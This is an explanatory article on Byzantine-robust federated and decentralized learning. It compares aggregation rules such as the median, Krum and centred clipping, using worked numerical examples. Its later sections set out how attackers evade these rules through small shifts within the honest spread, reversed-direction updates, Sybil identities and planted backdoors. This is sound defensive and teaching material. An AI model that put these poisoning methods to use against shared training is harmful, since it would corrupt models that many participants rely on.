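# Byzantine-robust asynchronous decentralized federated learning and model merging

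## What is being trained together, and what can go wrong?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the many participants who collected them. Each participant (a client) trains on its own data and sends out only the result, and a rule combines the results into a shared model. Model merging is closely related, but it combines models that different people have already finished training, usually by averaging their parameters, the numbers a model learns. In both cases, the combined model depends on contributions from parties who may have no reason to trust one another.

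McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but too private to upload. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the idea for similar reasons. More recently, some projects have trained language models over the internet on strangers' computers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by contributors who could join without permission. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day public run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics processors, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Agora's nodes hold different parts of one model, so training involves more than averaging whole copies, but it still depends on work from unknown machines.

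### One round of federated averaging

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. McMahan and colleagues spread this work over many clients with Federated Averaging (FedAvg). A server holds the shared model $w_t$, and one round goes as follows.

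1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them $w_t$.
2. Each of these clients splits its data into batches and takes a step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$ on every batch $b$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It may go through its data several times.
3. Each client sends its changed model back and keeps its data.
4. The server averages the models, $w_{t+1} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m} w^{(i)}$, where client $i$ has $m_i$ of the $m$ examples that the chosen clients hold between them.

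Each client sends an update, which here is a whole model but could be a gradient or a change in the parameters. If every client took a single step on all its data, averaging the models would amount to averaging the gradients, and the round would equal one ordinary training step on the pooled data. FedAvg reduces communication by having clients take many local steps between messages. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, McMahan and colleagues divided the images evenly among 100 clients and reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training needed 99,000 steps to reach the same accuracy, and each step would require a round of messages in a federated system.

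### No server, no waiting, or no second round

Decentralized federated learning has no central server. In gossip learning, each node (or peer) alternates between training on its own data and exchanging models with a neighbour in the network. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (Colin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic averaging scheme, in which a node wakes up, picks a neighbour at random, and both replace their values with the average of the two. If four nodes hold 0, 4, 8 and 12, and the nodes with 0 and 12 meet, both then hold 6. The exchange leaves the sum unchanged, so the overall average stays at 6 while the values draw together. On a suitably connected network, the remaining error shrinks like $e^{-ct}$ over time $t$, where $c$ is larger when the network is better connected.

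An asynchronous server changes the model as soon as one client's update arrives, without waiting for the clients that are still computing. The model may have changed $\tau$ times since that client received it, so the server updates version $t$ with a gradient $g$ computed on version $t-\tau$: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_{t-\tau})$. The number $\tau$ is called the update's staleness. According to the survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), most analyses assume that staleness has an upper bound.

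In distributed computing, "asynchronous" has a stricter meaning, which is that there is no guaranteed limit on how long a message takes. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) use this meaning for a system without a server in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*. Their nodes still count rounds, but each node moves on once it has received a quorum of $q$ messages and ignores later messages for that round.

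In a single merge, participants instead finish training their models and average them once. Whether this works depends on the parameters the models started from. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same ones, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model. FedAvg meets this condition in every round, because all clients start from $w_t$. People who merge models usually meet it by choosing checkpoints (saved models) that descend from the same base model. Unlike FedAvg, though, a single merge has no later rounds in which honest contributions could dilute a bad one.

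### What goes wrong with a plain average

**Byzantine clients.** A Byzantine client may send anything at any time. The word comes from a parable about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send conflicting messages. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one such client can take over a plain average completely. If $n$ clients send vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and the last one wants the average to be $U$, it sends

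$$V_n = nU - (V_1 + \dots + V_{n-1}),$$

and everyone else's contribution cancels. With nine honest clients that each send 1, an attacker who wants an average of −5 sends −59. Fixed unequal weights do not help, since the same algebra works for any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero. The exact trick requires the other updates, but an attacker who has to guess their sum misses the target by only a tenth of the error in the guess.

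An attacker can corrupt gossip averaging by reporting the same value at every exchange, even if that value is not extreme. Each exchange moves the neighbour halfway towards the attacker's value, and in a connected network all the honest nodes drift to it.

A **straggler** is an honest client whose updates arrive much later than the others'. If nine clients finish in a minute and the tenth takes an hour, a server that waits for everyone needs an hour per round, while one that drops the tenth client loses its data. Which clients get dropped is rarely random. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that phones usually qualify for training at night, when they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so the average at any given hour is weighted towards regions where it is night.

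Using the late update can also set training back. Take a model with one parameter $w$ and loss $w^2/2$, so that the gradient is $w$, and let the step size be 0.5. Starting from $w = 10$, three steps with fresh gradients give 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If a client now delivers a gradient that it correctly computed at $w = 10$, the server subtracts 5 and moves the parameter to −3.75, three times as far from the minimum as before.

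**Non-IID data.** Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients if each client's examples look like a random draw from the whole. They seldom do. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* separates several ways in which clients can differ:

- The inputs differ, as when people write the same words with a different slant.
- The labels differ in frequency. Outside Australia, kangaroos turn up mostly in zoos.
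- The same label covers different inputs, for instance parked cars with and without snow.
- The same input gets different labels, because people disagree about the sentiment of a sentence.
- Some clients simply have far more data than others.

Most experiments with artificial splits vary only the frequency of the labels, so they test a narrow part of this list.

When all clients compute gradients at the same model, differences in their data do no harm, because the average of their gradients is the gradient of the average loss. These differences become a problem when clients take many local steps before averaging. Suppose one client has the loss $w^2/2$ and another has $9(w-10)^2/2$. If both train to convergence, they reach 0 and 10, and the plain average is 5, but their joint loss is smallest at 9. Repeating the round does not help if both clients train to convergence every time, because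 they return to 0 and 10.

The effect of uneven data across clients varies a good deal. McMahan and colleagues trained a digit recogniser to 99% accuracy in 20 rounds when each client held a random sample, but needed 229 rounds with the same settings when most clients held only two of the ten digits. Their language model for Shakespeare's plays instead trained faster on uneven data, reaching its target in 41 rounds when each client was a speaking role and 192 when the data was evenly shuffled. They suspect that a few roles with many lines made local training unusually productive.

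### What an attacker may know and do

Papers on the subject write $f$ for the number of Byzantine clients and $h = n - f$ for the number of honest ones, out of $n$ in total. They usually make pessimistic assumptions about the Byzantine clients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, for example, model a single "omniscient but not omnipotent" adversary that controls all the Byzantine clients and knows the learning objective, the algorithm and the data. It can send different messages to different nodes. It can also delay honest nodes' messages, but not indefinitely, and it cannot alter or forge them.

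Real attackers will often know less, but the assumption is partly realistic. The server sends the model to every participant, so an attacker who controls one client can normally read the parameters. How often that client takes part depends on the setting. One phone among hundreds of millions may never take part twice, while a hospital in a small consortium may take part in every round.

Researchers assume collusion because one person can easily control several clients, and because cooperating clients can do things that a lone client cannot. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a server that, instead of averaging the updates, picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This rule rejects an extreme value from a single attacker, but two attackers can defeat it. Suppose seven honest clients all send 0, the first attacker sends 900, and the second sends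 112.5, which is the mean of all nine numbers. The mean has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks 112.5.

A crashed client does much less harm than a Byzantine one, because it only stops sending updates and cannot choose when that happens. If the server averages the updates it has, it loses one client's data. If it counts the missing update as zero, as Blanchard and colleagues do, one silent client in ten shortens the step by a tenth. A Byzantine client can also stop sending, at a moment the attacker chooses. Without a bound on delays, nobody can tell a silent node from a slow one, which limits how many messages a node can wait for. If three of ten nodes are Byzantine, a node that waits for eight messages, counting its own, may wait forever, so it has to proceed with seven. Three of those seven may come from the attackers, and the node then misses the messages of three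 honest nodes.

Limits on the number of attackers assume that one attacker cannot pose as several participants. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can always do this except under unrealistic assumptions. A newcomer can prove that it is a separate participant only by doing a task that one machine could not do for two identities at once. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ten participants, or as any number if the checks take place one after another. By Douceur's formula, a system that tolerates a share $\varphi$ of bad identities tolerates only a share $\varphi/g$ of bad participants when each of them can pose as $g$. If the system tolerates one third bad identities and $g = 10$, it tolerates only one bad participant in thirty.

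Protocols with a proven tolerance therefore usually assume that there are no Sybil identities. El-Mhamdi and colleagues fix the set of nodes and let honest nodes authenticate the sender of each message. Authentication would achieve little if anyone could register new senders. Open systems cannot fix the set, so they have to require some resource, such as computation, for each identity. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) notes that one vote per node fails once false identities outnumber honest ones. One scheme in its comparisons requires each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes five seconds of processor time. One processor could create a thousand identities under that scheme in less than an hour and a half.

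### Three different goals

Papers that promise "robust" training may mean any of three things.

*Convergence* means that training settles at a model where the average loss of the honest clients has a gradient close to zero. It does not guarantee high accuracy. When clients' data differ, even a gradient close to zero is too much to expect. El-Mhamdi and colleagues guarantee only that the final gradient falls to a multiple of $K$, the largest distance between two honest nodes' gradients at the same model.

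*Agreement* means that honest nodes end with nearly the same model. An honest server ensures this by sending every node the same parameters. Without a server, attackers can push different nodes' models in different directions, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues separately require the largest distance between any two honest nodes' models to be small. Agreement alone doesn't make a model useful, since nodes could agree on a model with all parameters at zero. But convergence requires agreement, because a neural network's loss has many valleys, and a gradient from a node in one valley may be irrelevant to a node in another.

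*Absence of hidden behaviour* does not follow from a proof of convergence or agreement. A model may contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only on a few chosen inputs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the example of a model that labels green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture. Such a model can converge, and all honest nodes can hold identical copies of it. Overall accuracy, and even accuracy on each client's own data, may not reveal the backdoor.

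### An honest client that looks like an attacker

A small clinic may have a slow connection and the only patients in the network with a certain rare disease. Its update might arrive ten versions late and point away from everyone else's, partly because its patients are different and partly because it trained from an old model. An attacker could send the same vector at the same moment. The server cannot check the patients' records to tell whether the update is honest, because federated learning is meant to keep those records at the clinic.

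Papers disagree on whether the clinic should count as faulty. Blanchard and colleagues list stalled processes and biased data samples among the practical causes of Byzantine failures, which would make the clinic faulty by definition. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, by contrast, warns that late models may still hold important updates when data are non-IID. If the aim is a model that also works for the clinic's patients, the second view has to be right, because no other client can supply the information in the clinic's data. Attackers have good reason to send their updates on time and make them look ordinary. If they have access to the honest updates, they can match their size and spread, and a test based only on distance and delay may then rate the clinic as more suspicious than the attacker.

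## How can a server combine updates when some may be malicious?

The problem is simplest when the server is trustworthy, every client answers on time, and all clients draw their examples from the same distribution. Honest updates then differ only because each client computes its gradient on a different random batch. The server receives $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with one coordinate for each of the model's $d$ parameters. Up to $f$ of them may be arbitrary, and the server must estimate the average of the rest without knowing which vectors are honest. Statisticians call this robust mean estimation. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source library of defences, describes it as a building block of robust federated learning.

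### Five rules and five numbers

Suppose five clients report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 for a model with one parameter, and the client that sent 100 is Byzantine. The mean of the four honest values is 1.05, but the mean of all five is 20.84.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, which gives 1.1 here. The attacker could lower the median to 1.0 by sending −100 instead, but no value it sends can move the median outside the range from 1.0 to 1.1. As long as fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, the median of each parameter stays within the range of the honest values.

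For each parameter, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest values, a share $\beta$ at each end, and averages the rest. Removing one number at each end discards the honest 0.9 along with the 100 and leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the result is also 1.1. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both rules. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires a guess at how many attackers there may be, because $\beta$ must be at least as large as the Byzantine share.

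The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and looks for the location with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^n \|v - x_i\|.$$

In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 1.1. In more dimensions, every update pulls on $v$ with the same force regardless of distance, so an attacker gains nothing by moving its update further out in the same direction. The geometric median is robust if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. It has no closed formula, so the server approximates it with a series of weighted averages.

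Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the updates unchanged. To prevent the kind of collusion described earlier, Blanchard and colleagues score each update only by its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|x_i - x_j\|^2,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $x_i$. The lowest score wins. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, each client has two neighbours. The scores are 0.05 for 0.9, 0.02 for 1.0, 0.02 for 1.1, 0.05 for 1.2, and about 19,543 for 100. Krum breaks the tie in favour of the client with the smaller identifier, so it returns 1.0 if the clients stand in this order.

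Krum can also select a Byzantine update, but only if that update is close to honest ones. At most $f-1$ of its neighbours can be other attackers, and Krum's requirement that $2f + 2 < n$ ensures that at least two are honest. This requirement limits Krum to three attackers among ten clients, whereas the median tolerates four. The server also has to compare every pair of updates, which takes time of order $n^2(d + \log n)$. For 100 clients, that means computing 4,950 distances between vectors that may have billions of coordinates.

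Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping, which throws no update away but limits how far each one can pull. The server starts from a guess $v$, usually the previous round's result, and shortens any difference from $v$ that is longer than a radius $\tau$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

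With $v = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the differences are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 99, and clipping reduces the last to 0.5. Their mean is then 0.14, which moves the estimate to 1.14. Repeating the step converges to 1.175. This is a little worse than the median because the attacker still contributes a difference of 0.5, but sending a million would have the same effect as sending 100.

| Rule | Result for the five numbers | Server's work | Byzantine clients allowed | What the server must set |
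|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | about $nd$ | fewer than $n/2$ | nothing |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | about $nd$, plus sorting | fewer than $n/2$ | share to trim |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | about $nd$ per pass | fewer than $n/2$ | number of passes |
| Krum | 1.0 | about $n^2 d$ | $2f + 2 < n$ | $f$ |
| Centred clipping | 1.14 after one pass | about $nd$ per pass | proof covers up to $n/10$ | radius $\tau$ |

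### Two parameters at once

The rules nearly agree when updates have a single parameter, but they can differ a good deal when updates have two. Suppose five honest clients send (0, 4), (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0), and two attackers both send (10, 10). The coordinates of every honest update add up to 4, and the honest average is (2, 2).

The median of each coordinate is 3, so the coordinate-wise median is (3, 3). Its coordinates add up to 6, and it resembles nothing that an honest client sent. The trimmed mean, with two values removed at each end, is also (3, 3). Each coordinate is reasonable by itself, but neither rule accounts for how the coordinates are related: honest clients with a high first coordinate have a low second one.

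The distance-based rules compare whole vectors. The geometric median is about (2.35, 2.35), and it would stay there even if the attackers moved to (1000, 1000). Krum scores each update using its three nearest neighbours. The three middle honest updates tie with a score of 12, while the outer two score 28 and each attacker scores 258. Krum therefore returns one of the middle three, whose coordinates have the right sum. However, it may return (1, 3), which is as far from the honest average as (3, 3).

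*Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees that separate these cases. Box validity requires the output to lie in the smallest box that contains the honest vectors and has sides parallel to the axes, as (3, 3) does. Convex validity requires the output to be a weighted average of honest vectors, which here confines it to the line from (0, 4) to (4, 0). Convex validity is stricter, but it requires $n > (d+1)f$, so a server training a million parameters would need more than a million clients to tolerate one attacker.

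### Why the honest spread limits protection

A server that always outputs zero would resist every attack, as Yin and colleagues point out, but it would learn nothing. A useful definition therefore has to measure the distance from the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if its output $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x} - \bar{x}\|^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the honest updates, $\delta = f/n$ is the Byzantine share, and $\rho^2$ is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. The constant $c$ and the largest $\delta$ for which the inequality holds depend on the rule.

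Without attackers, $\delta$ is zero and the rule must return the plain average. If all honest updates are identical, $\rho$ is zero and the rule must return their common value. In every other case the definition permits an error, and some error is unavoidable. Suppose that at most one of ten clients is an attacker, and that nine clients send 0 while one sends 1. If the attacker sent the 1, the honest updates are identical and a robust rule must output 0. If an honest client sent the 1 and the attacker sent one of the zeros, the honest average is 1/9. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it still outputs 0 and its error is 1/9. If the one differing value were 10, the error would be ten times as large.

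An attacker can shift the result further when honest updates differ more. In an example from González and colleagues, three honest clients send first coordinates of 1, 4 and 7, and an attacker sends −4. The trimmed mean drops the attacker's −4 but also the honest 7, so it returns 2.5, although the honest average is 4. With the five numbers from the earlier example, the same procedure moved the result by only 0.05 because the honest values lay between 0.9 and 1.2.

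Larger batches reduce the spread, since averaging gradients over four times as many examples halves the noise. More clients do not help if the attackers' share stays the same. Yin and colleagues showed this for clients that each hold $b$ examples from the same distribution. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

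$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{b}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{bn}}.$$

With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the two terms are equal. With 10,000 clients and 1,000 attackers, the second term is ten times smaller, but the first is unchanged. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, apart from constants and factors that depend on $d$. The median adds a term of order $1/b$, which does not change the rate if each client has at least as many examples as there are clients.

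This error grows with $\delta$, whereas the general definition allows it to grow with $\sqrt{\delta}$. If one in a hundred participants is an attacker, the two rates differ by a factor of ten. Yin and colleagues get the better rate by also assuming that the noise in honest updates isn't too lopsided or that very large values are rare.

### How the rules compare in the worst case

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares rules without assuming a probability model. It requires that, for any $n$ vectors and any choice of $n-f$ of them as honest, the squared error be at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean. Smaller $\kappa$ is better, and no rule can achieve a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. The example with nine zeros and a single 1 gives exactly this minimum, 1/8 for ten clients and one attacker.

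With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the limit is also 1/8. Leaving out constant factors, Allouah and colleagues' formulas give about 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.1 for Krum and 1.3 for the two medians. As the number of attackers approaches zero, so does the trimmed mean's value, while the others stay near 1. The trimmed mean gets closer to the plain average as it trims less, but Krum always returns a single client's update, including its noise.

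Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved that Krum's best possible $\kappa$ lies between about 1.2 and 6.6 for the same 100 clients. On this scale, a randomly chosen honest client would have an expected squared error of exactly 1, so Krum can do worse than that. They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This variant, which has long been more popular than Krum, averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = n - f = 90$, its best possible $\kappa$ lies between 0.5 and 2.6. Among the five numbers, MultiKrum with $m=4$ averages the four honest ones and returns exactly 1.05.

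None of these values depends on the number of parameters, $d$, because Allouah and colleagues measure spread by adding up the variance of all coordinates, which already grows with the size of the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) instead limits the variance in each single direction, so the total can be $d$ times as large. It notes that coordinate-wise rules can then be worse than the best achievable error by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or 1,000 for a million parameters. Some methods from robust statistics avoid this factor, but according to Karimireddy and colleagues their running time grows with the square of $d$, which is impractical for a large neural network.

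### What can go wrong without an attacker

A median can be far from the mean even when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of clients that each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many clients there are. In another of their examples, where the noise is lopsided, the mean is 1.5 but the median stays near 1.26 as more clients are added.

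They then trained a digit recogniser on 16 machines with similar data, no attackers and one example per batch. Each digit class was half as common as the one before, so gradients from the two most common classes outnumbered all the others. Models trained with median-based rules learned only those two classes and did not exceed 75% accuracy. Models trained with the trimmed mean or centred clipping were not limited to 75%.

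Larger batches mostly solve this problem when clients have similar data, because each client's gradient then reflects several classes. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, report a smaller loss in a test with 20 honest clients, whose data were similar but again had rare and common digits. Plain averaging reached 98.79% accuracy, centred clipping 98.78%, the geometric median 98.62%, Krum 97.95% and the coordinate-wise median 97.72%, so the robust methods lost at most about one percentage point.

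Noise also weakens the proofs. Blanchard and colleagues show that Krum's output points, on average, within a fixed angle of the true gradient if the noise is small enough relative to the gradient. By their formula, with 100 clients and 10 attackers, the typical length of the noise must be less than about one twenty-first of the gradient's length. If the noise and the gradient are equally long, a client would need batches more than 400 times as large to meet the condition. As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise usually does not, so the condition eventually fails for any fixed batch size.

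Karimireddy and colleagues prove a guarantee for centred clipping with up to 10% attackers and $c = 4000$. At 10%, the guarantee allows a squared error of up to $400\rho^2$, so the output could be 20 times as far from the honest average as honest updates are from one another. They say they did not try to optimise the constants, and the rule did much better in their experiments. Centred clipping also needs a suitable radius $\tau$, which depends on the spread $\rho$, and the spread changes during training. Their bucketing paper therefore adds to its definition the requirement that a rule work without $\rho$ as an input. Centred clipping does not meet this requirement, although simple settings of $\tau$ worked well in their tests.

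The effect of these errors on the finished model depends on how they build up over many rounds. If all honest clients compute exact gradients on identical data, their updates coincide, and any rule with a finite $\kappa$ returns the correct update. Real clients use random batches, so their updates differ. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that the squared gradient then stops shrinking at a level proportional to $\kappa\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the batch noise. Longer training cannot remove this error, but momentum can, by averaging each client's gradients over time.

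### Trust scores, clusters and learned weights

All the rules so far treat the honest majority as the only evidence of what an honest update looks like. A server with some data of its own has another source. FLTrust assumes that the server holds a small, clean dataset for the same task. In each round the server computes its own update $g_0$ on these data and gives client $i$ the trust score

$$s_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr),$$

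where the cosine is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for updates at right angles. Anything that points away from the server's update gets no weight. The server then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the average weighted by the scores.

Suppose the server's own update in the two-parameter example is (2, 2). The attackers' (10, 10) points in the same direction and gets full trust, but rescaling shrinks it to (2, 2), which does no harm. The overall result is about (1.8, 1.8). Because the server compares clients with itself instead of with one another, this method can in principle work even when most clients are malicious. But it depends on the server's data, and honest clients will get low scores if they have kinds of examples that the server lacks. Ruan and colleagues leave trust-score methods out of their analysis because the server often has no clean dataset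 available.

FLAME, which is mainly a defence against backdoors, needs no data at the server. The server clusters updates by the angle between each pair and keeps only a group containing more than half the clients. It then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median, averages the updates, and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that remains. The method assumes that most clients are honest and that their updates point in similar directions, which is plausible when their data are similar. Too much noise lowers the model's ordinary accuracy, while too little may leave a backdoor in place.

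*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) presents FedLAW, a method in which the server learns how much weight to give each client. FedLAW minimises the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta)$ over the model $\theta$ and the weights $w$ together, where $\ell_i$ is client $i$'s loss. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and at most $s$ of them may be above zero. With $n$ clients, setting $s = n-f$ and the cap to $1/(n-f)$ forces the server to drop $f$ clients and weight the rest equally. A higher cap lets it favour some of the remaining clients over others.

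1. The server sends out the model, and clients return their gradients.
2. The server takes a trial step with the current weights and sends out the resulting model.
3. Clients return their loss and gradient at the trial model.
4. The server raises the weights of clients whose original gradients still point in a useful direction at the trial model, and lowers those of clients that report a high loss. It keeps the $s$ largest weights, adjusts them to fit the limits, and takes the actual step from the original model.

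This requires two message exchanges per step. Parsa and colleagues argue that faster progress makes up for much of the extra communication. Their proof requires $2f + 2 \le n$ and assumes that no attacker's gradient is longer than the longest honest one, which the server is meant to enforce by clipping. The error bound grows with the square root of the number of attackers, even if their share stays the same, so the guarantee is weaker for larger federations.

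The published tests of FedLAW used 200 simulated clients and two standard image datasets split unevenly among them, a harder setting than the one assumed so far. When 40% of the clients trained on false labels and the data were moderately uneven, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-best defence, Bulyan, which combines Krum with a coordinate-wise rule, reached 62.2%. Against an attack that keeps malicious updates within the range of honest ones, FedLAW only matched the strongest older method.

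## How do attackers get past these rules, and what answers them?

Robust rules limit what attackers gain by sending wild values, and early tests mostly used crude attacks. In sign flipping, attackers send the negative of the honest average. In label flipping, they train as instructed but on false labels, for instance calling every 0 a 9 and every 1 an 8. Two papers from 2019 described more effective attacks, which exploit the error that even a robust rule has to permit. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives both attacks the same form. Every attacker sends

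$$\bar g + \zeta a,$$

where $\bar g$ approximates the honest average, $a$ is a direction and $\zeta$ sets how far to move in it. The two attacks differ in their choice of $a$.

### A shift inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that shifts each parameter by an amount based on its standard deviation. Honest updates differ because of batch noise, so a value one standard deviation from the mean looks ordinary. If attackers shift every parameter by about that much, no single value stands out, but the vector as a whole is wrong. When all clients have similar data, attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the clients they control, without seeing the honest updates.

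The attack succeeds completely against the median if enough honest values lie further out than the attackers' value. For example, if 24 of 50 clients are malicious and all send the same number, that number becomes the median when at least two honest clients send something more extreme. Baruch and colleagues calculate that attackers can shift by 1.75 standard deviations in this case. That looks too high, because their formula is based on two outliers among all 50 clients, when it should count only the 26 honest ones, which gives about 1.4. Their experiments used at most 1.5.

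Krum is even easier to attack. The expected squared distance between two honest updates is $2\sigma^2$ per parameter, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the honest updates. Between an honest update and one placed $z$ standard deviations from the mean, it is $(1+z^2)\sigma^2$, which is no larger if $z \le 1$. The attackers also send identical copies, which are at distance zero from one another, so they tend to get the best scores.

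In the original CIFAR-10 test, a small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When 20% of clients were attackers and shifted their updates by one standard deviation, accuracy dropped by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under a trimmed mean. These drops must be relative to the original accuracy, since accuracy can't fall 66 points from 59.6%. Krum's model therefore ended near 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Plain averaging did best, with a drop of 28%, because including the honest clients' updates reduced the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. Plain averaging is still unsafe, however, because a single extreme update can ruin it.

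### A reversed direction

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) chose $a = -\bar g$, so that with a large enough $\zeta$ attackers send a multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. Sign flipping is the special case $\zeta = 2$. They noted that most guarantees limit the distance between a rule's output and the true gradient, whereas training depends on the output's direction. A small step lowers the loss only if the output points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, so that their inner product is positive. If the true gradient is shorter than the permitted error, the output can point the opposite way from the true gradient without violating the guarantee.

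Xie and colleagues give an example for the median with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, which makes the median −0.1. This lies within the honest range but has the wrong sign. They prove that attackers can reverse the median's direction on average if they make up just under half the clients and the true gradient in every parameter is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{h-1}$. With $h = 13$ honest clients, that is 0.29 standard deviations. The condition becomes easier to meet as the model approaches a minimum, because the gradient shrinks. If the noise follows a bell curve, the attack can also work well above this bound, and so much earlier in training, because the lowest of 13 honest values lies on average about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean.

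To get past Krum, attackers must keep their reversed updates small. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker's nearest neighbours are the other two attackers and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which gives it a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, using 12 attackers against the median and 11 against Krum, the most each rule allows. Training failed under both rules when the reversed updates were small, but Krum resisted large ones. This explains why Blanchard and colleagues had not found the problem in their test, which used a large reversed vector. Because Xie and colleagues used the maximum number of attackers, their experiment gives little evidence of what a few attackers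 could do.

### How a small bias adds up

Suppose a rule returns the true gradient plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and attackers add a bias of 0.1 each round. In a single round, the noise hides the bias. Over 100 rounds, the biases add up to 10, and the random errors, which partly cancel, typically also add up to about 10. After 10,000 rounds, the bias totals 1,000 and the noise only about 100.

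The model's drift can stop once the gradient of the loss grows large enough to cancel the bias. If the loss is $\mu w^2/2$, the gradient is $\mu w$, and a constant bias $b$ holds the parameter at $w = b/\mu$, where the loss is $b^2/(2\mu)$ above its minimum. With $b = 0.1$, the parameter ends 0.1 from the minimum when $\mu = 1$, and 10 from it when the loss is much flatter, with $\mu = 0.01$. The excess loss is a hundred times larger in the flatter case.

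### Why the server must remember who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a large class of methods cannot avoid this kind of error. Their theorem covers any method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names separately in every round. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and Bulyan all belong to this class. For any such method and a large enough number of clients, there is a simple, strongly convex problem on which the final loss stays at least of the order of

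$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

above the minimum, where $\delta$ is again the Byzantine share. More rounds do not help.

An example with 100 clients shows why a server needs to track each client's updates across rounds. In one situation, all clients are honest, and each sends 10 with a probability of one tenth and 0 otherwise, perhaps because a rare kind of example sometimes lands in its batch. The true mean is 1. In another, 80 honest clients always send 0, while 20 attackers together send about ten 10s per round, varying the number to mimic chance. The honest mean is 0. A server that looks at one round at a time sees roughly ten 10s and ninety 0s in both situations, so it gives the same answer in both, and that answer must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

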